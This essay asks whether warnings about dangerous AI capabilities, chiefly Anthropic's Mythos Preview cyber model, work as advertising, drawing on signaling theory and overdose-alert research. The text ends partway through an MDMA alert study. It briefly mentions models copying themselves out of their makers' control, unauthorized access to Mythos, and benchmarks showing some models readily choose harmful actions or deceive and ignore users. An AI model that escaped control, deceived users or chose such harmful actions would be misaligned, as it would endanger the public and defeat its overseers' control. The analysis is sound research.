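# When warnings about dangerous AI capabilities act as advertisements

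## What is claimed about warnings and what would count as evidence

A dangerous-capability warning is a public statement that an AI model can do, or soon will do, something that could cause serious harm. AI companies and their former employees, governments and researchers issue such warnings, usually with the stated aim of making people careful. Some critics think the warnings also work as advertisements, because a model that could bring down a bank's computers sounds very capable.

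The best-known case is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, 2026. In it, the American company behind the Claude models announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to offer the model for general use. Much of the press summarized this as "too dangerous to release". Did the announcement make the people who heard it careful, or did it make them want the model?

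### What a dangerous capability is

A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone has yet used it for that purpose. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, help with building weapons, and the ability of a model to copy itself out of its makers' control. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if the model's capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Extreme harm means something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because the rule assumes misuse or unintended goals, a model can meet it and never hurt anyone, so a year without harm after a warning does not show that the warning was false.

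Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. Dangerous capabilities tied for the highest expected severity. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that, if organisations carry on as they are, such capabilities will lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. These figures summarise what experts believe, and nobody can yet check them against a record of real events.

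Most recent alarms are about cyber attacks. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, code that uses the weakness to do something the program's owner would not allow. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious weaknesses, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker with that list could crash other people's machines, but OpenBSD's maintainers found out first and repaired the fault. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the ability that lets an attacker discover weaknesses quickly also lets a defender find and patch them first.

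Biological capabilities can also be both useful and dangerous. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. That help is as useful to a vaccine laboratory as to someone trying to grow a pathogen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a starker case, in which researchers took a drug-discovery model, changed its objective from avoiding toxicity to seeking it, and had tens of thousands of candidate poisons within hours.

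Few customers would pay for a model that escapes from its developer, one of the dangers on the 2023 list, but most of the abilities that set off public alarms are ones that customers already want. In its *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model's cyber skills "inherently dual-use" and traced them to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Anyone who reads a warning about hacking therefore also learns something about how well the model writes software.

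### Who warns and who listens

Developers, the companies that train and sell advanced models, do much of the warning. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that leading American models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing (Associated Press, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News). Developers also warn about their rivals, at least in general terms. Anthropic expected that within about 18 months other groups would release models with hacking skills similar to its new model's (New York Times, *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, Miami Herald).

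Governments also issue warnings, and some can test the models themselves. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by Britain's state-run AI Security Institute, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, Mythos Preview also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

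Departing employees have a different standing because they give up a job to speak. Fortune (2026) compared three such moments: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in May 2023; Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024; and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who quit in September 2026 and called for a pause in development. Coxon drew far more attention than the others. Fortune attributes this to a public backlash against AI that existed by 2026, whereas in 2023 "Hinton's warning had to work entirely on its own persuasive merits". If that is right, part of the response to any warning comes from the public mood at the time.

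A warning about a dangerous AI capability reaches customers, investors, rival developers, governments, would-be misusers and the general public, and it can frighten some of them while attracting others. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that, ten days later, three Indian payments companies were pressing Anthropic for access to the model.

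The word "nervous" in that headline matters because the Indian companies wanted Mythos out of fear and planned to search their own systems with it. American officials reasoned similarly. They had blacklisted Anthropic in an unrelated dispute but were now negotiating for access. One of them explained why in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026): "You're worried about the Chinese attacking the energy grid. So you want Anthropic". Evidence that a warning scared people is therefore not evidence that it failed as advertising.

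It is harder to tell how misusers respond to warnings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on the day of the announcement. They were so quick that they may well have been looking for a way in before any warning reached them. The general public seems mostly put off. Fortune (2026) reported in April that 46% of voters held a negative view of AI and that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wanted people to tone down their talk about it. But much of the talk that had soured opinion was about jobs, electricity bills and children, and only part of it was about dangerous capabilities.

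### Three claims that need separate evidence

Public debate about these warnings tends to conflate three claims. The first is that warnings have a promotional effect, meaning they raise demand, investment or imitation, whether or not anybody wanted that. The second is that the people who issue the warnings intend this effect. The third is that the warnings are false or badly exaggerated.

Naureckas (2026), a media critic, mixes these claims in a typical way. He endorses a columnist's complaint that the industry depends on "wildly overwrought claims" about the destructive power of its products, under a headline suggesting that a company able to destroy the world could do wonders for a hedge fund. He is accusing the industry of both exaggeration and salesmanship, and he assumes that the sales pitch works. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) makes a scholarly version of the argument,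 claiming that the industry's elites actively cultivate alarm about the technologies they sell. This is a claim about intent, and it could be true even if the alarm led to no sales.

Each of the three claims can be true without the other two. Suppose a health department announces that an unusually strong batch of heroin is in circulation, and some users go looking for it. The notice has promoted the drug, even though the department did not want it to and the batch really is strong.

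An executive, on the other hand, might issue warnings purely as marketing and lose customers as a result. Fortune (2026) argued in August that talk of danger hurts the seller, citing airlines as an example. Airlines learned long ago to keep even the word "safety" out of their advertising, and the historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s they followed unwritten rules against any hint of danger.

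A warning can also be wrong in good faith. In 2025 OpenAI treated its GPT-5 Thinking model as having crossed a danger threshold and switched on extra safeguards, while saying it lacked definitive evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe similar precautions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one of those models fell short of the threshold, the warning about it was mistaken but not a lie, and it may not have led anyone to buy anything.

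A warning can also be only partly true. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence for the two skills Anthropic had claimed and assessed them separately. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at writing exploits, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Its advance at finding weaknesses was less clear. When the maintainers of curl, a very heavily audited piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* concluded that Mythos was real but also "in part, theatre."

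Tests like these settle whether a warning is true, but neither they nor a company's motives show whether it sold anything. The common inference that a warning must be hype because it sells the product is especially weak, since an accurate warning about a powerful product might sell it better than an exaggerated one that testers soon disprove.

### The comparison that matters

The promotional effect of a warning is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the conclusion depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. There are at least three reasonable choices. The developer could have kept silent, issued a quieter warning (such as a private notice to governments and software maintainers), or made an ordinary boast about having the best coding model yet.

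The measured effect of a warning on sales depends on what the warning is compared with. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 firms ask to buy a model after a loud public warning, and that 50 would have asked if the developer had said nothing, 150 after a quiet notice and 600 after a boast. The warning then brought in 450 more firms than silence would have and 350 more than a quiet notice, but 100 fewer than a boast. An official deciding whether to publish an alarm needs the comparison with silence or with a quieter version. A critic who calls alarm a sales technique needs the comparison with the boast, since a company that only wanted sales could have boasted. A warning is most likely to appear to increase demand when it is compared with silence, because firms that haven't heard of a model don't ask for it.

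Real announcements mix warnings with other things that could attract customers. On its April 7 page, Anthropic gave the warning but also credited Mythos Preview with the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tests, named eleven prominent partners and promised up to $100 million in free use. Any of these could have contributed to demand after the page appeared.

A rise in sales after a warning would not by itself show that the warning caused it. A model that is unusually good at code gives its maker a reason to warn and its customers a reason to buy, so warnings and sales would rise together even if no customer had read the warning. Developers also attach their gravest warnings to their strongest models, which are the most likely to sell anyway. Usefulness alone can explain much of the interest in Mythos. After Anthropic's models were suspended in June 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s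 AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted a former White House cyber official who said customers had been using Mythos to find weaknesses and test their defences.

Across 21 organisations, records of serious software flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos arrived. Epoch AI did not treat this rise as proof of the model's power, because the free credits had also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Timing can also mislead about why governments act. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had briefed senior federal officials before it went public, so the urgent meeting with the bankers may have been prompted more by that briefing than by the public warning.

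An experiment would give better evidence. Researchers could randomly split a group of buyers in two, show one half an announcement with the warning and the other half the same announcement with a boast in its place, and compare what each half is willing to pay. Bengio and colleagues describe "uplift studies" that use the same logic to compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. The weakness of a buyers' experiment is that it records what people say they would do, and companies are slower to spend money than to express interest.

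Outside the laboratory, researchers could compare demand for two similar models, one launched with a warning and one without, but good pairs are rare. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close to an early version of Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, but Epoch AI found that the version Anthropic's partners received was much stronger, so a gap in demand between the two might reflect ability alone. Warnings that come at a time the developer did not choose, such as those from a departing engineer, are more informative because they need not coincide with a product launch. Researchers would also need to measure demand carefully. Anthropic said it was bombarded with calls after the announcement, but the callers wanted information as well as access, and a call from a regulator asking how bad things are should not count as demand.

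### Failing and backfiring

A warning fails if it has no effect, and backfires if it makes people more likely to do what it warns against, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. Telling the two apart requires a baseline, an estimate of how many people would have acted without the warning. If 30 people in 100 would have tried a product anyway, the warning failed if 30 still try it, backfired if 45 do, and worked if 20 do. An observer who sees only those 20 may well report that people ignored the warning.

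Studies that find no effect need the same caution. Early uplift studies on biological weapons found little or no benefit from AI, but Bengio and colleagues point out that they were small and soon out of date, and a later one found that AI helped substantially. An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. If a warning puts off 15 cautious people and attracts 15 reckless ones, the total stays at 30 and the warning appears to have done nothing, even though reckless users have replaced cautious ones.

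Whether a promotional effect is also a boomerang effect depends on what the warning urged. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their systems, and the AI Security Institute told organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs. An Indian payments company that asks for Mythos to search its own systems is following that advice while also becoming a customer. If a criminal reads the same announcement and looks for a model with similar skills, the warning has backfired, even if no developer earns money from it.

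## How a warning about danger shows a buyer that a product is powerful

A payments company that reads about Mythos's hacking skills and then asks for the model has judged its quality, perhaps quite sensibly. The same ability often makes a model both dangerous and useful, so a buyer who believes the warning also has evidence that the product is good, and can want it without enjoying danger or misunderstanding it.

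### The buyer's sum

Consider a company that is deciding whether to pay for access to a new model. It cannot see how capable the model is, so it begins with a guess. It then hears a dangerous-capability warning and revises the guess, according to how much more often developers warn about capable models than about ordinary ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the result:

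chance that the model is capable, given a warning = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the company's guess before the warning, a is the share of highly capable models that draw warnings, and b is the share of ordinary models that draw them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being highly capable, and that developers issue warnings for 60% of highly capable models and 10% of ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be highly capable, and 120 of those would carry a warning. Of the 800 ordinary models, 80 would carry one. So 120 of the 200 models with warnings would be highly capable, and a warning raises the company's estimate from 20% to 60%.

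If a capable model is worth 100 to a company and an ordinary one is worth 20, a model that the company thinks has a 20% chance of being capable has an expected value of 36. If a warning about the model's danger raises that chance to 60%, the expected value rises to 68. At a price of 50, the company would buy the model only after the warning.

The company will still subtract any private harm, meaning harm to the person or firm using the product. If it expects the model to cost it more than 18 in leaked data, broken systems or lawsuits, it won't buy. But it won't subtract external harm, which falls on other people, unless it cares about them or worries about a regulator. Otherwise, it will pay 50 for a model that will cost it 10 and other people 10,000.

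A careful buyer also learns from the absence of a warning. Only 80 of the 800 models without a warning are capable, so the chance that such a model is capable drops to 10% and its value to 28. The average value across all 1,000 models is still 36, so warnings cannot raise the average value that a buyer who updates correctly assigns to AI models. They raise the value of models that carry warnings and lower the value of those that don't. Warnings can still increase total sales, since a company that would have bought nothing at 36 now buys one model in five.

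The warning persuaded the company to buy because developers warned about capable models six times as often as about ordinary ones. If developers also warned about half of all ordinary models, 400 of the 520 warnings would be false alarms. A warning would then raise the chance that the model is capable only to about 23% and its value to about 38, and the company would not buy. The table varies the false-alarm rate, keeps everything else fixed and assumes no private harm.

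| Ordinary models that draw a warning | Chance of a capable model after a warning | Expected value | Decision at a price of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88% | 91 | Buys |
| 10% | 60% | 68 | Buys |
| 25% | 37.5% | 50 | Indifferent |
| 50% | 23% | 38 | Declines |

How strongly a warning suggests that a model is powerful depends on how often the buyer believes ordinary models draw warnings. Frequent warnings therefore lose their effect as advertisements, though perhaps slowly, because a newcomer to AI may still think warnings are rare after they have become routine.

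A developer that exaggerates a danger keeps the extra sales, but every developer loses credibility. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for AI risks, notes that customers observe the reputation of a firm or an industry more easily than the quality of a single product. If the same is true of warnings, one company's false alarms make buyers give less weight to another company's true warning.

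### Why withholding persuades more than talk

Issuing a warning takes little money or effort, so the developer of an ordinary model can issue one too. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when an act can separate strong candidates from weak ones. In his example, employers cannot tell workers who produce 1 from workers who produce 2, so they pay 2 to anyone with enough schooling and 1 to everyone else. Schooling adds nothing to output, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

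If employers ask for 1.5 units of schooling, the more productive worker gains by studying, ending up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 instead of 1. The less productive worker would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and so does not study. Employers can then tell the two apart by their schooling. If employers ask for only 0.8 units, both kinds of worker study and employers can't tell them apart. The same is true at any level of schooling if it costs both kinds the same. A costly signal in this sense is an act that makes a claim believable because the act would be expensive for someone whose claim was false.

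Keeping a model off the market costs the developer revenue, so it looks like a costly signal. But Spence's condition requires a signal to cost less for developers with better models, and holding back a better model costs more revenue than holding back a worse one. That order can reverse only if releasing the better model would also hurt its developer.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a general release would earn 50 for the developer of a dangerous model and 15 for the developer of a harmless one. Releasing the dangerous model would also cost its developer an expected 45 in lawsuits, emergency repairs and lost trust, so that developer gives up only 5 by withholding it, while the developer of the harmless model gives up 15. If withholding a model earns its developer a reputation for extraordinary ability worth 10, only the developer of the dangerous model withholds, and buyers can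 infer that a withheld model is powerful. If the reputation is worth 20, both developers withhold and buyers learn nothing.

Withholding a model therefore persuades buyers that it is powerful to the extent that they think the developer would have paid for the damage from releasing it, or would have cared about that damage. A developer that expected no consequences would lose more by holding back its best model than a weaker one, so buyers would have no reason to treat the withholding as proof of ability.

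Anthropic gave up only some potential sales in April 2026 when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published a system card without also putting the model on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Logan Graham as saying that feedback on the model had been "overwhelmingly clear" before the company settled on a restricted launch. But once their free credits ran out, the selected organisations would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) fed into the model and $125 per million that it produced.

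Those customers may have done more for the warning's credibility than the lost revenue did. They included Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, whose own specialists could have exposed an ordinary model within weeks. The AI Security Institute, which has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, added an outside test. Checks like these make it harder to get away with a false alarm. If they cut the false-alarm rate, which the table varies, from 10% to 2%, a warning raises the model's expected value to 91 instead of 68. Officials want verification to keep companies honest, but it also makes a true warning a better advertisement.

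Reputation can also help make a warning credible. Spence limited his essay to signallers who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation, and he treated the cost of the signal as a substitute for it. There are few AI developers, and they release models every few months, so buyers can remember whose warnings proved true.

### Critics who help to sell what they criticise

A product's opponents, like its maker, can vouch for its power. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that, as *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) puts it, "both needs and feeds the hype" around a technology. A critic who attacks a product for being too powerful accepts the seller's account of what it can do. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applies the idea to talk of AI catastrophe.

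The clearest cases involve products that do not work. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* discusses software that supposedly reads emotions from people's faces, which has a poor scientific basis because people express emotions in different ways. In 2021 the American senator Jeff Merkley warned that governments could use such software to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. His warning might justify banning the software at protests, but it also supports the manufacturers' main claim, that the software works. It could therefore speed the software's spread into hiring and criminal investigations, where nobody has restricted it.

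In the buyer's calculation, a critic who has not tested a product is as likely to raise the alarm about a useless one as about a good one. A buyer who realises this still puts the chance that the product is good at 20%. A buyer who mistakes the critic for a tester raises that estimate to 60% and may pay 50 for something worth 20. The employers in Spence's model eventually correct such errors because they see how workers perform after hiring. An employer that uses emotion-reading software to reject applicants never sees how those applicants would have performed, so its mistake about the software can last.

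Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes an even longer delay. The paper argues that promises and fears about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, keep investors interested because they concern a future with no fixed date and nobody can check them now. It counts uncertainty about human survival among the things that sustain this interest. The argument is theoretical. It rests on statements by industry leaders and does not measure whether fear brought in any money. It also needs a mechanism other than the buyer's sum, because anyone can issue an uncheckable warning for free and a careful investor would discount it. One the paper proposes is the fear of missing out, which does not depend on investors weighing the evidence carefully.

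The best-developed argument that a warning can advertise a product concerns Facebook, which is perhaps also the case critics of AI warnings most often have in mind. After the 2016 American presidential election, much of the press blamed false stories on Facebook for the result. The journalist Joseph Bernstein replied in a 2021 essay for Harper's. Facebook earns its money by convincing advertisers that it can influence its users, so Bernstein argued that it could hardly deny that false stories on its pages influenced them too. He concluded that the company and its fiercest critics agreed about its unique power to persuade. Techdirt's *Most Information About Disinformation Is Misinformation* quotes the essay at length and adds that if a few memes on Facebook can swing an election, the site should also be able to sell a lot of beer.

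Bernstein found a precedent in *The Hidden Persuaders*, a 1957 bestseller in which Vance Packard told Americans that advertisers were using psychology to manipulate them. Packard got his information from the researchers who sold these methods to advertisers, and they had every reason to seem able to read consumers' minds. His exposé spread their claims to readers who included their customers.

The Facebook case also fits the distinction between private and external harm, because the harm falls on voters who believe false stories rather than on the advertisers who pay for the persuasion. An advertiser who reads that Facebook manipulates people therefore sees a reason to buy its ads without seeing any danger in doing so.

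There is less evidence that the alarm sold any advertising. Techdirt cites no figures for how much advertisers spent in response. The research Bernstein used also suggests that the alarm was exaggerated. More than 90% of the Facebook users in one study had never shared an article from a fake-news site. Another study estimated that the false stories in its database would have shifted vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point if each had been as persuasive as a television advertisement. Cory Doctorow concluded on Pluralistic that advertising salespeople have proved only that they can persuade the people who buy advertisements.

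Facebook did not act as if it welcomed critics' claims about its power, either. Lawfare's *The Disinformation Industrial Complex*, a podcast with Bernstein, covers his surprise when the company's public relations staff cited his essay, which had cast doubt on those claims. A firm that profited from the alarm on balance would have had little reason to spread the rebuttal. Perhaps Facebook feared regulators more than it valued any boost the alarm gave to sales. Stein, in *A corrective to the disinfo corrective*, complains that Bernstein comes close to treating disinformation researchers as conspirators who prop up online advertising. But a critic can advertise a product without any conspiracy, even while sincerely trying to stop it.

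### Whether danger tracks usefulness

A warning about danger should make a buyer think a model is useful only if dangerous models are usually useful too. For hacking, the link is strong enough that Anthropic now sells the dangerous skill to defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company put the withheld model's successor into a security product in August 2026.

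Dangerous knowledge seems to follow the same pattern. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared the general ability of many language models with their results on a test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. More capable models tended to know more. The test gave higher scores for knowing less, and those scores had a correlation of −81% with general ability, where −100% would be a perfect inverse relationship. A buyer who hears that a model knows a worrying amount of chemistry can therefore guess that it is good at other things. The models compared are now old, and knowing facts about weapons is far from being able to make one, but the buyer's inference depends only on the link with general ability.

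Unlike warnings about what a model can do, warnings about how it tends to behave give a buyer little evidence that it is powerful. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose harmful actions in four areas, including biology and hacking, and found little connection between the results and a popular ranking of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, near the top of the ranking, showed one of the strongest tendencies to misbehave, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly ranked, behaved much better than most of the models above it. A warning that a model may deceive its users or ignore their instructions is thus about equally likely for a strong model and a weak one. The buyer still puts the chance that the model is capable at 20% and its value at 36, but now has a new private harm to subtract.

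A warning can advertise a product in this way only if it contains good news about the product's ability, such as "it can break into almost any system." A warning that "it sometimes does things you told it not to do" contains no such news. Many real announcements include both kinds of warning.

The most capable models may not draw the most warnings. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, built a formal model of a laboratory that must decide whether to publish verified evidence of danger while a competitor is watching. In the model, advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, as the buyer assumes. But an advanced laboratory has more to lose if its warning prompts the competitor to speed up, so it keeps quiet more often. In Ding's worked example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones.

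The audience in Ding's model is a rival, but the same selection would affect a customer. If the warning rates in the buyer's calculation fall in the same proportions, a warning raises the chance that the model is capable to 49% and its value to about 59. The company still buys at a price of 50, but it now accepts a private harm of only 9, half as much as before. This result depends on developers fearing rivals more than they want customers. A developer that mainly wants customers would warn most loudly about its best model, so the buyer would have no reason to discount the warning.

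### What benchmarks already tell the buyer

A warning can change a purchase only if it adds to what the buyer already knows, and developers publish test scores alongside their warnings, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Suppose the price is 50, leaving private harm aside. A company that has studied the scores and is already 90% sure that the model is highly capable values it at 92. A warning raises that to about 98, but the company would have bought anyway. A company that starts with only a 5% chance that the model is highly capable moves to 24%, which is still too low for it to buy. The warning changes the decision only for buyers who start between about 9% and 37.5%. They are interested but unconvinced, and often they cannot interpret a benchmark. *Signaling to Experts* extends Spence's account to markets where some buyers can judge quality better than others.

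Benchmarks sometimes miss what a warning conveys. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the hacking tests first used to compare them, so anyone relying on those tests in April would have judged the two about equal. Only newer, harder tests showed Mythos Preview's lead at writing exploits. For some weeks, then, the warning was a better guide to this skill than the published scores.

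Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public test of how well models find weaknesses in source code, so buyers had to rely on Anthropic's account and on reports from its partners. The partners' reports were mostly favourable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as an elite security researcher but said that it had found no new kinds of flaw. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. A warning can inform or mislead buyers most when there is no good benchmark.

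Even when a warning tells buyers nothing new about what a product can do, it may make the sales pitch easier to believe, because a seller that admits a drawback can seem more honest about the product's merits. Most studies of such two-sided messages are about ordinary consumer goods and medicines.

### Who expects to bear the harm

Warnings about AI probably attract buyers most when the harm would fall on someone else. Airlines avoid talking about danger because their passengers would be in the crash, but a bank that uses a model to search its own software does not expect the model to attack the bank. However, some drug users take an overdose alert as a sign that the drug is strong, even though they would bear all the harm.

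Buyers may also fail to weigh harm to others that they would have cared about, because they don't foresee it. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) examined how developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, think about risk. These developers, who are customers for AI models, were better at spotting risks tied to the use of their own product than at anticipating wider harm to society, partly because they had little guidance.

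Contracts can also reduce private harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes AI vendors that promise to cover certain customer losses, and insurers, including Munich Re and several start-ups, that sell policies against AI failures. If the company in the example expects a private harm of 25, it declines, because 68 less 25 is below the price of 50. If the vendor agrees to cover 10 of the 25, the company buys. The promise is also a costly signal, because a vendor whose model failed often would have to pay out repeatedly. According to the paper, it is too early to tell whether such cover makes developers more or less careful.

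Cyber warnings describe a harm that the simple sum leaves out, one that the buyer faces whether or not it buys the model. If criminals will soon have models like Mythos, a bank cannot protect itself by refusing to use one. Suppose the bank expects to lose 12 to criminals using these models and thinks that owning one would prevent half the loss. The model is then worth another 6 to the bank, which will accept a private harm of up to 24 instead of 18. A more frightening warning increases this extra value, which benefits whoever sells the defence.

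## Drug users who look for the batch in an overdose alert

An overdose alert is a public notice that an unusually strong or contaminated batch of a drug is in circulation. Coroners, health departments and police issue these alerts, and since they don't sell drugs, nobody can suspect them of trying to increase sales. The alerts are a hard test of the idea that warnings attract buyers, because a warning should attract buyers least when they would bear all of the harm, and anyone who seeks out the batch may die of it. Even so, researchers who interview drug users after these alerts have repeatedly found some who went looking for the batch.

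### What people did after an alert

After a rash of fatal overdoses in New Jersey in the early 1990s, the state's health department interviewed 160 people who injected drugs. Officials blamed the deaths on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid up to 50 times as strong as heroin. Freeman and French (1995), in *What is the addicts' grapevine when there's 'bad dope'?*, report that television was the most important formal source of news about the outbreak, though the drug users did not trust it on the subject. Freeman and French concluded that broadcasting a warning does not guarantee that people will avoid the drug. Fielden and Marsh (2007), in *It's time for Canadian community early warning systems for illicit drug overdoses*, cite the New Jersey work for their view that only a minority of users will look for a drug they think is stronger, though they call the evidence "scant".

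Miller (2007), in *Media reports of heroin overdose spates*, interviewed 60 injectors at two needle exchanges in Geelong, Australia, in 2000. Here too, a substantial minority said they had sought out stronger batches. None had changed how they injected, or how much, after a media report of a "killer batch", and none had passed the news on to other users. Very few had lived through a cluster of overdoses themselves.

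The case that researchers cite most often began on May 5, 2011, when the coroners' service in British Columbia, Canada, warned that "higher potency heroin" was circulating. Buxton (2023) reports that police found street heroin at 50% purity instead of the usual 20%, so a person who injected their usual amount would have taken two and a half times as much heroin as expected. The warning gave only the province as the location, and drug users and the staff who worked with them assumed that it meant Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, a poor district with a large drug market. The heroin was in a neighbouring region.

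Kerr, Small and colleagues (2013), in *'It's more about the heroin'*, interviewed 18 people in Vancouver who were injecting heroin. Nearly all had heard the coroners' warning about strong heroin. Many said they had looked for it, and nearly all said they had done nothing to lower their risk of overdose. The warning failed for those who carried on as before. It may have backfired for those who went looking, but that is harder to establish because participants' memories of the warning had become mixed up with users' constant talk about whose heroin was good. Some might have sought the strong batch on a friend's recommendation even without the warning.

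These studies don't reliably show what share of people seek the batch. A better estimate comes from a larger set of Australian interviews in 2022, with 700 people who used ecstasy or other stimulants and 879 people who injected drugs. About half of the stimulant users and a quarter of the injectors knew of an alert from the past year. Among those who had seen one, fewer than one in ten had tried to get the drug, about a quarter had taken extra precautions and about a fifth had told their peers. The share who seek the drug may be higher when the alert is about strong heroin, because some of the alerts people remembered were about ecstasy that contained other drugs, which few people would look for.

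Drug alerts now reach most of the people they are meant for, at least in Australia. *Informing Drug Alerts in Australia (IDAA) Survey* (Akhurst, Pierce and colleagues, 2024) found that 77% of the drug users surveyed online in 2023 had seen or heard one in the previous five years.

### How people reacted to fentanyl itself

Fentanyl later spread through most of the American heroin supply, and several researchers asked users what they thought of it. These interviews are weaker evidence about alerts, because they concern a lasting change in the market that users learned about from friends, dealers and the news as well as from officials. They are still useful because the users knew the danger well.

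Somerville, O'Donnell and colleagues (2017), in *Characteristics of Fentanyl Overdose*, interviewed 64 opioid users in three Massachusetts counties in April 2016. 88% blamed suspected fentanyl for the rise in deaths, and 42% had overdosed in the previous six months. Most said that fentanyl's arrival had not changed how they got opioids, though some had sought it out and others had tried to avoid it. This may be partly because heroin buyers often couldn't tell whether a bag contained fentanyl, and so had little choice. The researchers recruited some of them through programmes that teach overdose prevention, so the group was probably better informed than most users.

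Opinion was more divided in Florida, where Rigg and Kusiak (2023) interviewed 30 people for *Perceptions of fentanyl among African Americans who misuse opioids*. Fifteen avoided fentanyl, seven put up with it and eight preferred it to every other opioid. Those who avoided it spoke of friends who had died and of their own overdoses, and constant reports of deaths in the news and on social media had added to their fear. Many also disliked the drug because the high was short and it knocked them out. Publicity about the danger therefore seems to have put some people off, though its effect is hard to separate from that of their own experience. The sample was only 30 volunteers, so these proportions can't be generalized to Florida's opioid users.

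*Just another thing for me to stress off of* (Lorvick, Hemberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on a study in Oakland, California, of people who used opioids with other drugs. Urine tests showed fentanyl in 17 of the 58 participants who had not reported using it, and the researchers told them individually. Most of the 17 were angry, surprised or uneasy. Several then remembered an unusually strong recent high, and one described it as "too much of a good high". Although they had liked at least part of the experience, few wanted to take fentanyl on purpose. They talked about changing dealers or taking smaller doses, and many doubted that they could avoid fentanyl altogether.

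Young adults in *Perspectives on rapid fentanyl test strips as a harm reduction practice* (2019) reacted in much the same way when a test strip showed fentanyl in their drugs. They described throwing the drug away, starting with a small dose or making sure other people were present. One participant told a friend whose heroin had tested positive to take it in portions, and the friend injected a quarter of the planned dose at a time.

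These people had not chosen fentanyl, and they learned about it from someone who was talking to them about their own drugs. That probably made them more likely to be cautious than a broadcast alert would have. The Oakland team offered advice and naloxone, the antidote to an opioid overdose, along with the test result.

### An experiment with ecstasy alerts

*Risk communication about high‐dose MDMA* (Keygan, Willoughby and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on alerts about MDMA, the main drug in ecstasy pills. The researchers analysed answers from 625 Australians who had taken MDMA in the past year. Of these, 441 saw a mock alert about high-dose pills and imagined owning pills that seemed to match it. The other 184 saw no alert and imagined owning pills that might contain twice the standard dose. Everyone who said they would take the drug then chose a first dose, which the researchers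 compared with the person's usual one.

| Intended response | Saw an alert | Saw no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Would not take the pills | 45.4% | 20.7% |
| Would take a smaller first dose than usual | 46.7% | 69.0% |
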